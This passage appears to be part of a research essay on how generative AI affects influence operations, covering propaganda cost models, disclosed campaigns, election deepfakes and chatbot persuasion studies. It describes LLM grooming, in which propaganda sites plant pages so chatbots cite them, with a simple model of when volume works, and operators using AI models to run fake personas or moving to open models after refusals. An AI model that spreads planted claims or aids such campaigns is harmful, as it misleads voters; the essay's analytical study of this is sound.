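Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money a propagandist could save on short social media posts at the prices of the time. A post costs

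w/L

if a person writes it, and

(w/(αL) + IC)/p

if a model drafts it and a person reviews it. Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. The speedup α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post. IC, the inference cost, is the price of having the model produce one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. The formula divides by p because the operator also pays to generate and review the drafts that nobody uses. If the inference cost is negligible, AI is cheaper whenever α is greater than 1/p, which is the condition from the first section in different symbols.

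Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. The range for α, from 2 to 10, came from studies of programmers who used AI assistants. For an example, take a wage of $5.47, 15 posts an hour, a speedup of 6, an inference cost of one cent, and 75% usable drafts. By hand, a post costs 5.47/15, or about 36 cents. With the model, it costs

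(5.47/90 + 0.01)/0.75 = $0.094,

a saving of 74%.

Because the inputs were so uncertain, Musser calculated costs for 10,000 random combinations of them. Writing a post by hand cost about $0.44 on average, more than the $0.36 in the example, because slow writers raise the average cost by more than fast writers lower it. On average, AI broke even when about 25% of its drafts were usable, and a highly reliable model saved up to 70%. Over ten million posts, a model with 75% usable drafts saved about $3 million, but the plausible range was $430,000 to $9.4 million.

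Models have become much cheaper to run since then, but this saves little if a person still reviews each draft. Setting the inference cost to zero in the example lowers the cost of a post only from 9.4 cents to 8.1, and nearly all of the remainder is the reviewer's time. If an operator posts drafts without reading them, only the inference cost remains, which Musser put at between a twentieth of a cent and 2.4 cents even in 2023. DCWeekly's operators seem to have skipped most reviewing, because a careful reviewer would have deleted the model's notes. Better models make skipping review less risky, so a campaign today could plausibly save almost the entire cost of writing.

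Cheaper content doesn't reduce a campaign's other expenses, and Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than producing content. At the Social Design Agency, for example, a 70% cut in the cost of content would have let the same budget produce 1.18 times as much. Even free content would have raised that to only 1.28 times.

Musser also models AI companies' attempts to catch propagandists. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a 4% chance of detection per draft is enough to make a language model not worth using when 75% of its drafts are usable. But a propagandist can also download an open model, which no company monitors. According to a summary from CSET, Musser's research centre at Georgetown University, a detection rate of about 1% may be enough to make propagandists switch to an open model. Bans may therefore affect which model propagandists use more than whether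 they use one.

A case from February 2026 fits this prediction. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort used AI models running on the operators' own computers, but also had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

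### What AI has added to later campaigns

The similarly titled *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews with people who counter propaganda in Taiwan and India, such as fact-checkers and journalists, and with people who make political content in India. The interviews suggest that AI mostly saves effort. It helped with translating content, converting it between formats such as text and video, and getting past human and automated detection. All three help a foreign operator, but only evading detection directly helps keep content in front of an audience.

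Operation Overload, a Russian campaign, sends fabricated videos and images to journalists and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, apparently hoping that debunking the fakes will expose more people to them. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 items from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025, most of them made with AI. Monthly output more than tripled. But this method depends on a few newsrooms paying attention, and a fact-checker who receives three similar fakes has little reason to write three articles.

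In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University analysed documents belonging to GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Gigax reports in *Vanderbilt Researchers Warn* that GoLaxy had built profiles of thousands of American political leaders, and that the researchers warned campaigns could now tailor propaganda to individuals. A profile might help an operator decide whom to approach and what to say, but it is not evidence that anyone received a message or believed it. The earlier experiments on tailored messages found no clear advantage over generic ones.

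An operation that Anthropic described in 2025 was closer to the "AI swarms" that some researchers predict. A commercial operator used the company's model, Claude, to run accounts for about 100 fake people on X and Facebook. Claude was used to write for them and to select when each account should comment, like or share, which reduced the labour of running the accounts as well as of writing. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but interaction is weak evidence of influence, and none of their posts went viral.

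OpenAI has published the most audience figures. It rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity on one platform that does not spread, to six, for operations that provoke a policy response or violence. The middle categories depend on whether real users, news media or prominent people pick up the material.

| Operation | Main route to an audience | Observed reach | Category |
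|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs, linked to China | Fake accounts on X | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Vague Focus | Fake news accounts on several platforms | One account with 17,000 followers, probably hijacked | Low 2 |
| Burke Institute, Russia | A fake institute, social media posts and Telegram channels | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
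| Bogus Bylines, Iran | Articles pitched to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark, Russia | A front organisation and forged leaks | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

OpenAI found that Tech and Tariffs, at the bottom of the table, falsely accused the company of exposing its users' data but reached no popular real accounts. A related Chinese campaign against American data centres also failed to spread much, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral, because it wants to build data centres. OpenAI also warned that the one large follower count in Vague Focus was suspect, because the account had been inactive for almost ten years before it reappeared in 2024.

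The operators of the Burke Institute mostly used ChatGPT to promote the institute on social media. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website by its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. Copying real scholarship costs nothing and gives a site more authority than AI-generated essays would.

By comparison, the Iranian operators in Bogus Bylines used AI in two ways. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve the articles and pitches they sent to editors at small and medium-sized publications. They also generated batches of social media comments. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the comments attracted few likes, views or replies, while one of the outlets that took the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers.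 AI made both easier to produce, but only the articles came with an existing audience, which did not necessarily read them.

Dark Clark was the first category five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Its operators ran a supposed research centre through an invented person called Mia Clark. They hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and who wrote much of the centre's research. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content, though they did use it for some forged documents and scripts for fake recordings. 何's *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (2026) mentions false audio that circulated during protests in Bolivia and a TikTok video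 claiming that Ecuador was recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine.

OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Most of their reach came from editors who accepted articles and researchers who worked in good faith. The KGB had used both kinds of help in India. But some of what OpenAI knows about the operations' success comes from the operators' own reports, and the operators had reason to exaggerate.

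In a more direct comparison from the February 2026 report, accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar posted comments that ChatGPT had written in batches. Some comments received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. Every comment in a batch cost the same to fabricate, so cost cannot explain the difference in views. OpenAI thinks the accounts' popularity was a main reason, though some comments may also have been better than others.

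Even a small channel can collect views with AI content. Stop News, an operation whose videos featured an AI newsreader, had only about 1,900 followers on YouTube but drew about 255,000 views across 50 videos. However, OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that news media had cited them. On TikTok, its most viewed video had 63,300 views and its least viewed had 87.

Producing more content might also influence people through repetition, because they tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers how AI could let many accounts repeat a claim in different words, avoiding the identical text that can reveal such campaigns. This requires the same people to see several versions, and most of these campaigns had trouble reaching anyone at all.

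### Articles written for chatbots

Producing articles in bulk could be worthwhile even without human readers if chatbots use the articles, as the Social Design Agency hoped they would use its knowledge base. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, publishes millions of articles a year, mostly copied from Russian state media and Telegram channels, but attracts few visitors. Many researchers suspect that the network is aimed at AI systems, and they call this tactic "LLM grooming". Companies could train new models on the articles, or a chatbot could find them while searching for an answer.

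A simple model shows when volume would matter. Suppose a chatbot reads k pages chosen at random from N genuine pages and M planted ones on a topic, where both numbers are large compared with k. The chance that it reads at least one planted page is about

1 − (N/(N + M))^k.

If a search tool reads five pages at random and 100 genuine pages are available, five planted pages give a 22% chance that it reads at least one planted page, and 500 make it almost certain. If there are no genuine pages, one planted page is enough. Real search tools favour reputable sources, which can cancel much of the advantage of volume.

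Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether grooming works. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited ten leading chatbots for the ratings company NewsGuard and found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants to questions about Latvia's 2026 election and found that the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to sources that hostile states own or influence.

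The two audits measured different things. NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims the network was known to have spread, which shows what can happen when a user asks about one of them. The Latvian study counted citations in answers to questions about an election, which is closer to what voters would encounter. A chatbot can also repeat a claim without citing the network, or cite the network while rejecting the claim. The chatbots had also changed between the two studies.

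In the Latvian study, the language of the question affected how often assistants cited hostile sources far more than the Pravda network did. Answers in Russian cited hostile sources 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions. If each Russian-language answer that cited hostile sources did so once, and 1% of those citations were to Pravda sites, only about one in 300 Russian-language answers would have cited the network. Hostile citations did not increase before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute them mostly to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

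Chatbots do much worse on topics that few reliable sources cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Because of how the topics were chosen, the figure does not describe ordinary use, but it suggests that a single obscure site can supply most of an answer when there are no competing sources.

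In another test, the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the European Union. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them.

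An American case from October 2026 shows how little content an operator may need. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, and about half of its answers cited a network of sites that posed as local newspapers and promoted Democratic candidates. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed that candidate first and linked to the Beacon. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

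One person could write 16 stories without AI, so AI was not essential in Kalamazoo. It is more useful to an operator who wants to fill many such gaps at once. Sixteen stories for each of the 435 House districts would be 6,960 stories, or about 74 days of output at DCWeekly's average rate in 2023. Each site would still have to rank high enough for the search tool to use it, and none of these audits measured whether people who read the answers believed them or voted differently.

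## AI fakes in elections from 2023 to 2026

DCWeekly and the Pravda network produced text in bulk. In elections, the fear is that a single fake recording of a candidate, released just before the vote, could change the result. Many people believe this happened in Slovakia in September 2023.

### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist. The supposed plan included buying votes from the country's Roma minority. The conversation never took place, and AI had generated both voices. Savoia, in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, also describes a fake posted by the far-right party Republika, in which Šimečka seemed to promise to raise the price of beer.

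The crude clip about election fraud showed a still image of the two speakers. The sound was poor enough that it didn't seem authentic, according to the International Press Institute, but subtitles made the words easy to follow. Šimečka and Tódová denied it immediately, and fact-checkers confirmed that it was fake, but Slovakia's pre-election silence period, when the media may not discuss election news, made the clip harder to correct.

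People passed the clip on through social networks and chain emails. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and president of the Supreme Court, posted it to a Telegram account with more than 10,000 followers, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023). Other prominent politicians shared it too, so the forger didn't have to pay for much of the distribution. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, wrote that tens of thousands of people heard it, while Savoia refers to millions who heard the two recordings. The lower figure is more plausible in a country of about 5.4 million people, but nobody can count chain emails and private messages.

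Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, won the election. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, and commentators took the gap between the polls and the result as a sign that the clip had caused his defeat. The Dial stated flatly that the clip "swung" the vote.

The exit polls are poor evidence that the clip changed votes. Pollsters interview people who have just voted, so the exit polls would already include any votes the clip had changed. If an exit poll differs from the result, it has mismeasured how people voted. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) suggest in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that this probably happened because many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them. A difference between the last polls taken before the clip appeared and the result would be better evidence of a late swing, though that difference could also have other causes.

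The margin was also large compared with the clip's likely audience. Fico's party, Smer, won about 681,000 votes and Progressive Slovakia about 533,000, a gap of 148,000. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two, so the clip would have had to make about 74,000 people switch to decide which party came first. If only tens of thousands heard it, most or all of them would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer.

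Fico's party finished first but needed two coalition partners to govern. One of them, the Slovak National Party, cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. A much smaller shift than the one needed to change first place could therefore have affected who governed, but nobody has shown that the clip won the Slovak National Party any votes.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip had a large effect because it motivated disenchanted voters, who might otherwise have stayed at home, to vote for Fico. This is more plausible than many voters switching sides, because these people already disliked Šimečka. But each extra Smer voter changes the gap by only one vote, so mobilisation alone would have needed to bring out 148,000 people to decide the result. The paper, written in early 2024, calls its analysis speculative because of missing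 data.

Slovaks had many reasons besides the deepfake to vote for Fico. Only 18% trusted the outgoing government, support for Ukraine was fading, and most people regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. More than half already believed false stories about election manipulation, so the deepfake gave them a new example of what they thought was happening. De Nadal and Jančárik conclude that blaming the deepfake overlooks this demand for Fico's message. But they doubt the claim that misinformation hardly matters in rich countries, because the studies behind it cover few places with as little trust in the news as Slovakia.

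### Seventy-eight cases from 2024

More than half a dozen large democracies voted in 2024, and several organisations collected examples of AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that distribution costs more than fabrication, reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their results.

In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. The most common use in these cases was campaigning, such as translating a candidate's speech into a language the candidate doesn't speak. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. The database also included four financial scams that used politicians' faces, and excluding them leaves 39 non-deceptive cases out of 74.

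Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content made without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. At a hypothetical $300 each, all 39 would have cost $11,700. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

The best-known American case was a robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man responsible received a $6 million fine. The call was a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it had much effect, since people would have had to believe that the president was phoning to ask them not to vote.

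The cost estimates are convincing about money, but forgers also face other obstacles. An impersonator may refuse the job or later talk to the police. A person with a voice-cloning program needs no accomplice and can make a recording the same evening they think of it. Some of the 39 fakes might never have been made without AI, even though all of them would have been affordable without it.

Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, remained more common than AI fakes in 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found seven cheap fakes for every AI fake in its collection of misinformation about the US election. A fact-checker in India reviewed about ten for every AI fake, and in Bangladesh the ratio was above 20 to one. These ratios are based on items, not views, so they could understate AI's share of the audience if AI fakes were unusually popular.

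A press-based collection like *WIRED*'s is also limited to fakes that journalists notice, which tend to be striking, in a language they read, and posted in public. A clip that circulates among family members on WhatsApp may never reach a database. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* notes that its own database and three similar ones each held fewer than 100 examples a few months after the US presidential election, while a broader one at Purdue University held just under 500, going back to 2017. None of these databases is representative. The finding that half of election deepfakes are harmless therefore describes only 78 known cases, and the true share could be quite different.

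Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless found that AI misinformation had much less impact than people had feared in every country that had voted by then. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, similarly found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024). Researchers could easily miss a small effect in any of these elections, but a large one would have been harder to overlook.

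### $187 million of AI advertising

American campaigns used AI much more openly in 2025 and 2026. In New York's 2025 mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo ran AI-made advertisements about Zohran Mamdani, drew wide criticism for them and lost. In California in 2026, AI videos helped make the candidate Spencer Pratt famous, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. The videos often placed Pratt and his opponents in comic-book scenes. Fans made many of them, and Pratt shared some.

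Pratt's case is some of the better evidence that cheap production can increase exposure. A campaign could not have hired animators for so many videos, but supporters made and shared them for free. Viewers could tell that the scenes were invented, so the videos worked as entertainment and advertising rather than as forgeries.

Spending on AI advertisements was far higher in the congressional midterms of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 33 AI advertisements in its first report in May. By early September there were 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By 11 October there were 220 videos and spending had reached $137 million. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026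 midterms*, reported that this total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024 and that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

The $187 million was spent on distributing AI advertisements, not on making them. It includes advertisements in which AI only replaced stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. However, Wesleyan's researchers find AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and they warn that they miss some.

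According to the October figures, promoting each video cost an average of about $620,000. If filming a conventional advertisement had cost $30,000, filming would have been less than 5% of the total, and making it free would have let a campaign buy only about 5% more advertising with the same money. A campaign might still choose AI to show an opponent doing something the opponent never did, which ordinary filming could not do.

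Most of these advertisements also came from candidates and political action committees that paid for them openly, unlike the operators of covert campaigns. Viewers who know that a video comes from a candidate's opponents can discount it. A Russian contractor could make an identical video but could not legally buy airtime for it on Texas television.

The sponsors were open about their role, but more than 70% of the AI videos did not disclose that AI had helped make them, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The legal guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly requiring labels, but that there was no federal rule. An unlabelled video was therefore not necessarily illegal.

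Some of the more deceptive advertisements appeared in the Texas Senate race. A Republican committee, Citizens for Sanity, spent six figures on a campaign with a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, wearing a dress and singing a 15-second parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later published an advertisement in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. PolitiFact reported that Citizens for Sanity's AI advertisements had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times by late June. The number of people who saw them was probably lower, because that count includes repeat views.

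Talarico won, though the other side had also spent much more on advertising. His supporters accounted for only 27% of the $96 million spent on the race in the two weeks to 11 October, according to *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). NPR's headline on the midterms as a whole was that AI advertisements "didn't sway voters". The story, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

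However, an election result cannot show what effect an advertisement had. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. Republicans also generally did badly in 2026, and nearly all the AI advertisements supported them, so comparing winners and losers would make AI look harmful to its users even if it had no effect. A better test would compare the responses of similar voters to the same attack made with and without AI. Still, Talarico's win is hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes are overwhelmingly effective, because his opponents had money, months of time and legal access to every major channel.

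### Deepfakes compared with text and real video

Experiments can separate the effect of the medium from a campaign's other effects. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented political scandals to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans as video, audio or text. Up to half of the participants found the deepfake videos credible, but the same stories were about equally credible when presented as audio recordings or text headlines. If people believe a headline as readily as a video, cheaper video adds less to a campaign than its realism suggests.

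Those deepfakes are now several years old, and newer ones look better. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that participants in a Utah Valley University study rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos. This is good evidence that people struggle to recognise deepfakes, but it doesn't show how much a forger gains by choosing video over writing.

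In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues gave 7,609 Americans political messages from 72 real clips, either as videos or as detailed transcripts. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw the video, but video had a much smaller effect on their attitudes and intended behaviour. A flawless deepfake would look exactly like a genuine video, so this smaller effect is a rough upper limit on how much more it could persuade people than the same message in writing. The limit is rough because most of the clips were ordinary persuasion, and a shocking confession might depend more on being seen and heard.

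Ordinary editing can also misrepresent what a politician said. In 2024 someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so he appeared to predict his rival's victory. The picture and voice were genuine, so viewers had no signs of AI generation to notice.

Researchers at New York University showed more than 1,000 people advertisements by fictional candidates, some with labels disclosing the use of AI. According to Slashdot's summary, participants trusted candidates less when their advertisements had the labels, even when the use of AI was harmless. With attack advertisements, the label hurt the attacker more than the target.

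The label's wording also mattered. One of the researchers said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that participants who saw no label, or saw Michigan's label calling the content "manipulated", usually guessed that someone had used video editing. They rarely thought of AI unless the label named it. The backfire on candidates may be smaller in an actual race, because real candidates have parties and reputations that fictional ones lack. It would also be rare if most AI videos carry no label, and campaigns that know about it have a reason to leave the label off.

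### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Deepfakes could also help politicians who never make one. If voters know that AI can fake a recording, a politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation. Participants learned about real scandals, then read hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Calling the story misinformation helped the politician more than apologising or saying nothing. The tactic worked when the scandal was reported in text but was largely ineffective when it was shown on video.

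That exception is reassuring because people expect deepfakes to discredit video, but it may not last. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and participants may have trusted video because they had seen few good fakes. The finding about text also suggests that politicians could get much of the dividend before deepfakes existed, by crying "fake news".

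Other results suggest that doubt spreads to genuine material. Barari and his colleagues found a large partisan gap in how accurately people judged real videos, but no such gap for deepfakes. FiftyPlusOne describes a test for political consultants in which AI disclaimers made people more distrustful of both real and fake videos. These results make it easier to see how a politician might escape punishment for something caught on camera, though neither shows that this has happened.

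Experts interviewed for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried about this kind of general doubt. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to believe nothing. These are informed predictions. Measuring the effect in a real election would require a genuine recording that a politician denied and an estimate of how voters would have reacted without the denial.

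Chatbots may be of little help to voters trying to settle such disputes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

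The liar's dividend depends on how common people think fakes are, so it could grow even if people encounter no more fakes than before. In a Slovak survey reported by the Adapt Institute, four in ten respondents said they had come across deepfakes in recent months. Some may have mistaken genuine videos for fakes, but even a mistaken belief that fakes are common helps a politician who wants to deny a recording. De Nadal and Jančárik also point to the reverse danger, that politicians will share a deepfake and claim they believed it was real.

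### Where a cheap fake could matter more

The most obvious time to release a fake is in the last days before a vote, as with the Zinoviev letter in 1924. In a simple model, late release works better when the fake soon stops spreading. Suppose a fake convinces 2,000 new people a day for two days and then stops spreading, while corrections change the minds of 30% of the remaining believers each day. Releasing it two days before the vote leaves 3,400 believers on polling day, while releasing it two weeks before leaves only about 50. But if the fake keeps convincing 2,000 people a day until the vote, the earlier release works better and leaves about 6,600 believers.

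Late release therefore works best for a story that loses attention quickly, and early release for one that a campaign can keep promoting. The Texas advertisements were something a campaign could keep promoting. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, and Zelly Martin, a communication researcher, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would already have happened by then. Nobody has measured whether early or late release does more harm in practice.

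AI makes forgery faster, which helps a forger who is reacting to an event in the final week of a campaign. It adds less when the forger plans the release date, because a human impersonator could record the fake a month in advance. The Slovak clip could have been a reaction to a late event or planned in advance.

AI more plausibly makes a difference in small languages. A foreign intelligence service can easily find an English-speaking actor but may struggle to find someone who can imitate a particular Slovak politician, a problem that voice cloning removes. This is still conjecture, because a local forger could hire a local mimic, and the people who spread the Slovak clip included Slovak politicians with their own followings. Platforms may also have fewer moderators who understand a small language, though Slovak fact-checkers responded quickly.

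In places with few fact-checkers, a fake may survive longer and is less likely to enter a database, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that no fakes circulated. The record from Bangladesh suggests that forgers in such places may not need AI, since simple fakes made without it were much more common there. It is unknown whether this will change as AI tools spread.

A fake may more easily persuade a politician's supporters to stay at home than to change their loyalties. Before Pakistan's 2024 election, fake recordings appeared to show the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan and other leaders of his party calling for a boycott, according to *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media*. Supporters who believed the recordings had reason to comply, and Khan could not easily appear in public to deny them. Candidates backed by his party still won more seats than any other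 group, although some supporters may have stayed at home because of the recordings.

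## Persuasion by chatbots in conversation

Everyone who heard the fake recordings of Šimečka or Imran Khan heard the same words, whereas a chatbot can ask a voter why she opposes a policy, respond to her reason, and try another argument if the first fails. Canvassers have always done this, but each can talk to only one household at a time.

Influence operations could therefore give personal attention only to a few important people, such as diplomats or editors. To hold ten million conversations of 14 minutes each, an operator would need nearly 1,200 people working full time for a year, even if they never had to wait for a reply. The Social Design Agency had about 100 staff. A language model could hold the same conversations for about $500,000, based on the five cents per conversation that one group of researchers paid in early 2025.

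But the operator would also need ten million people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot. Most experiments avoid that problem by paying participants.

### Conversation compared with a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments on the subject, which recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

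To measure what dialogue adds, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than its message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

These gains are per person, and having a conversation takes much more effort than reading a short message. If a campaign can get 100 people to read its message, offering them a conversation instead would have a larger total effect only if at least 66 to 71 of them took part (1/1.52 and 1/1.41). Paid participants easily meet that threshold, but people scrolling through a social media feed probably would not.

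Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.43 points on average and no more than one point with any method. The researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, trained models on conversations that came with details such as age and party, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The earlier experiment with GPT-4 had found no significant advantage for tailored messages, but a gain this small would have been easy to miss.

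The model's instructions mattered more. The researchers compared eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. Offering plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

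Chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

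Some participants in the experiment talked to a version of Meta's Llama model that was explicitly instructed to use fabricated information. It persuaded people no better than the same model with the ordinary information instructions. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, it suggests that lying was not what made the models persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of pushing a model to produce as many claims as it can.

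The models were also arguing for policies, such as a change in taxation, and could use any true fact that favoured them. Storm-1516 needed people to believe that Ukraine's president had bought a particular set of jewels, which no true fact supports. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot could convince people that an invented event had happened.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

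Until recently, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and found almost no average difference between AI and humans. But its search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

Newer models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In three of the four experiments, the conversations covered ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and could win up to £1,000.

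| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. (The last two rows compare the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6.)

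The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made its replies slower and shorter. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did.

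This is the best evidence so far that cheap production can increase persuasion. In the rough formula from the first section, AI usually raises the number of items. Here it raised the effect on each person, because it could present three times as many claims to someone who was already paying attention. But tripling the number of claims added only 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling, and there is a limit to how many claims a reader can take in.

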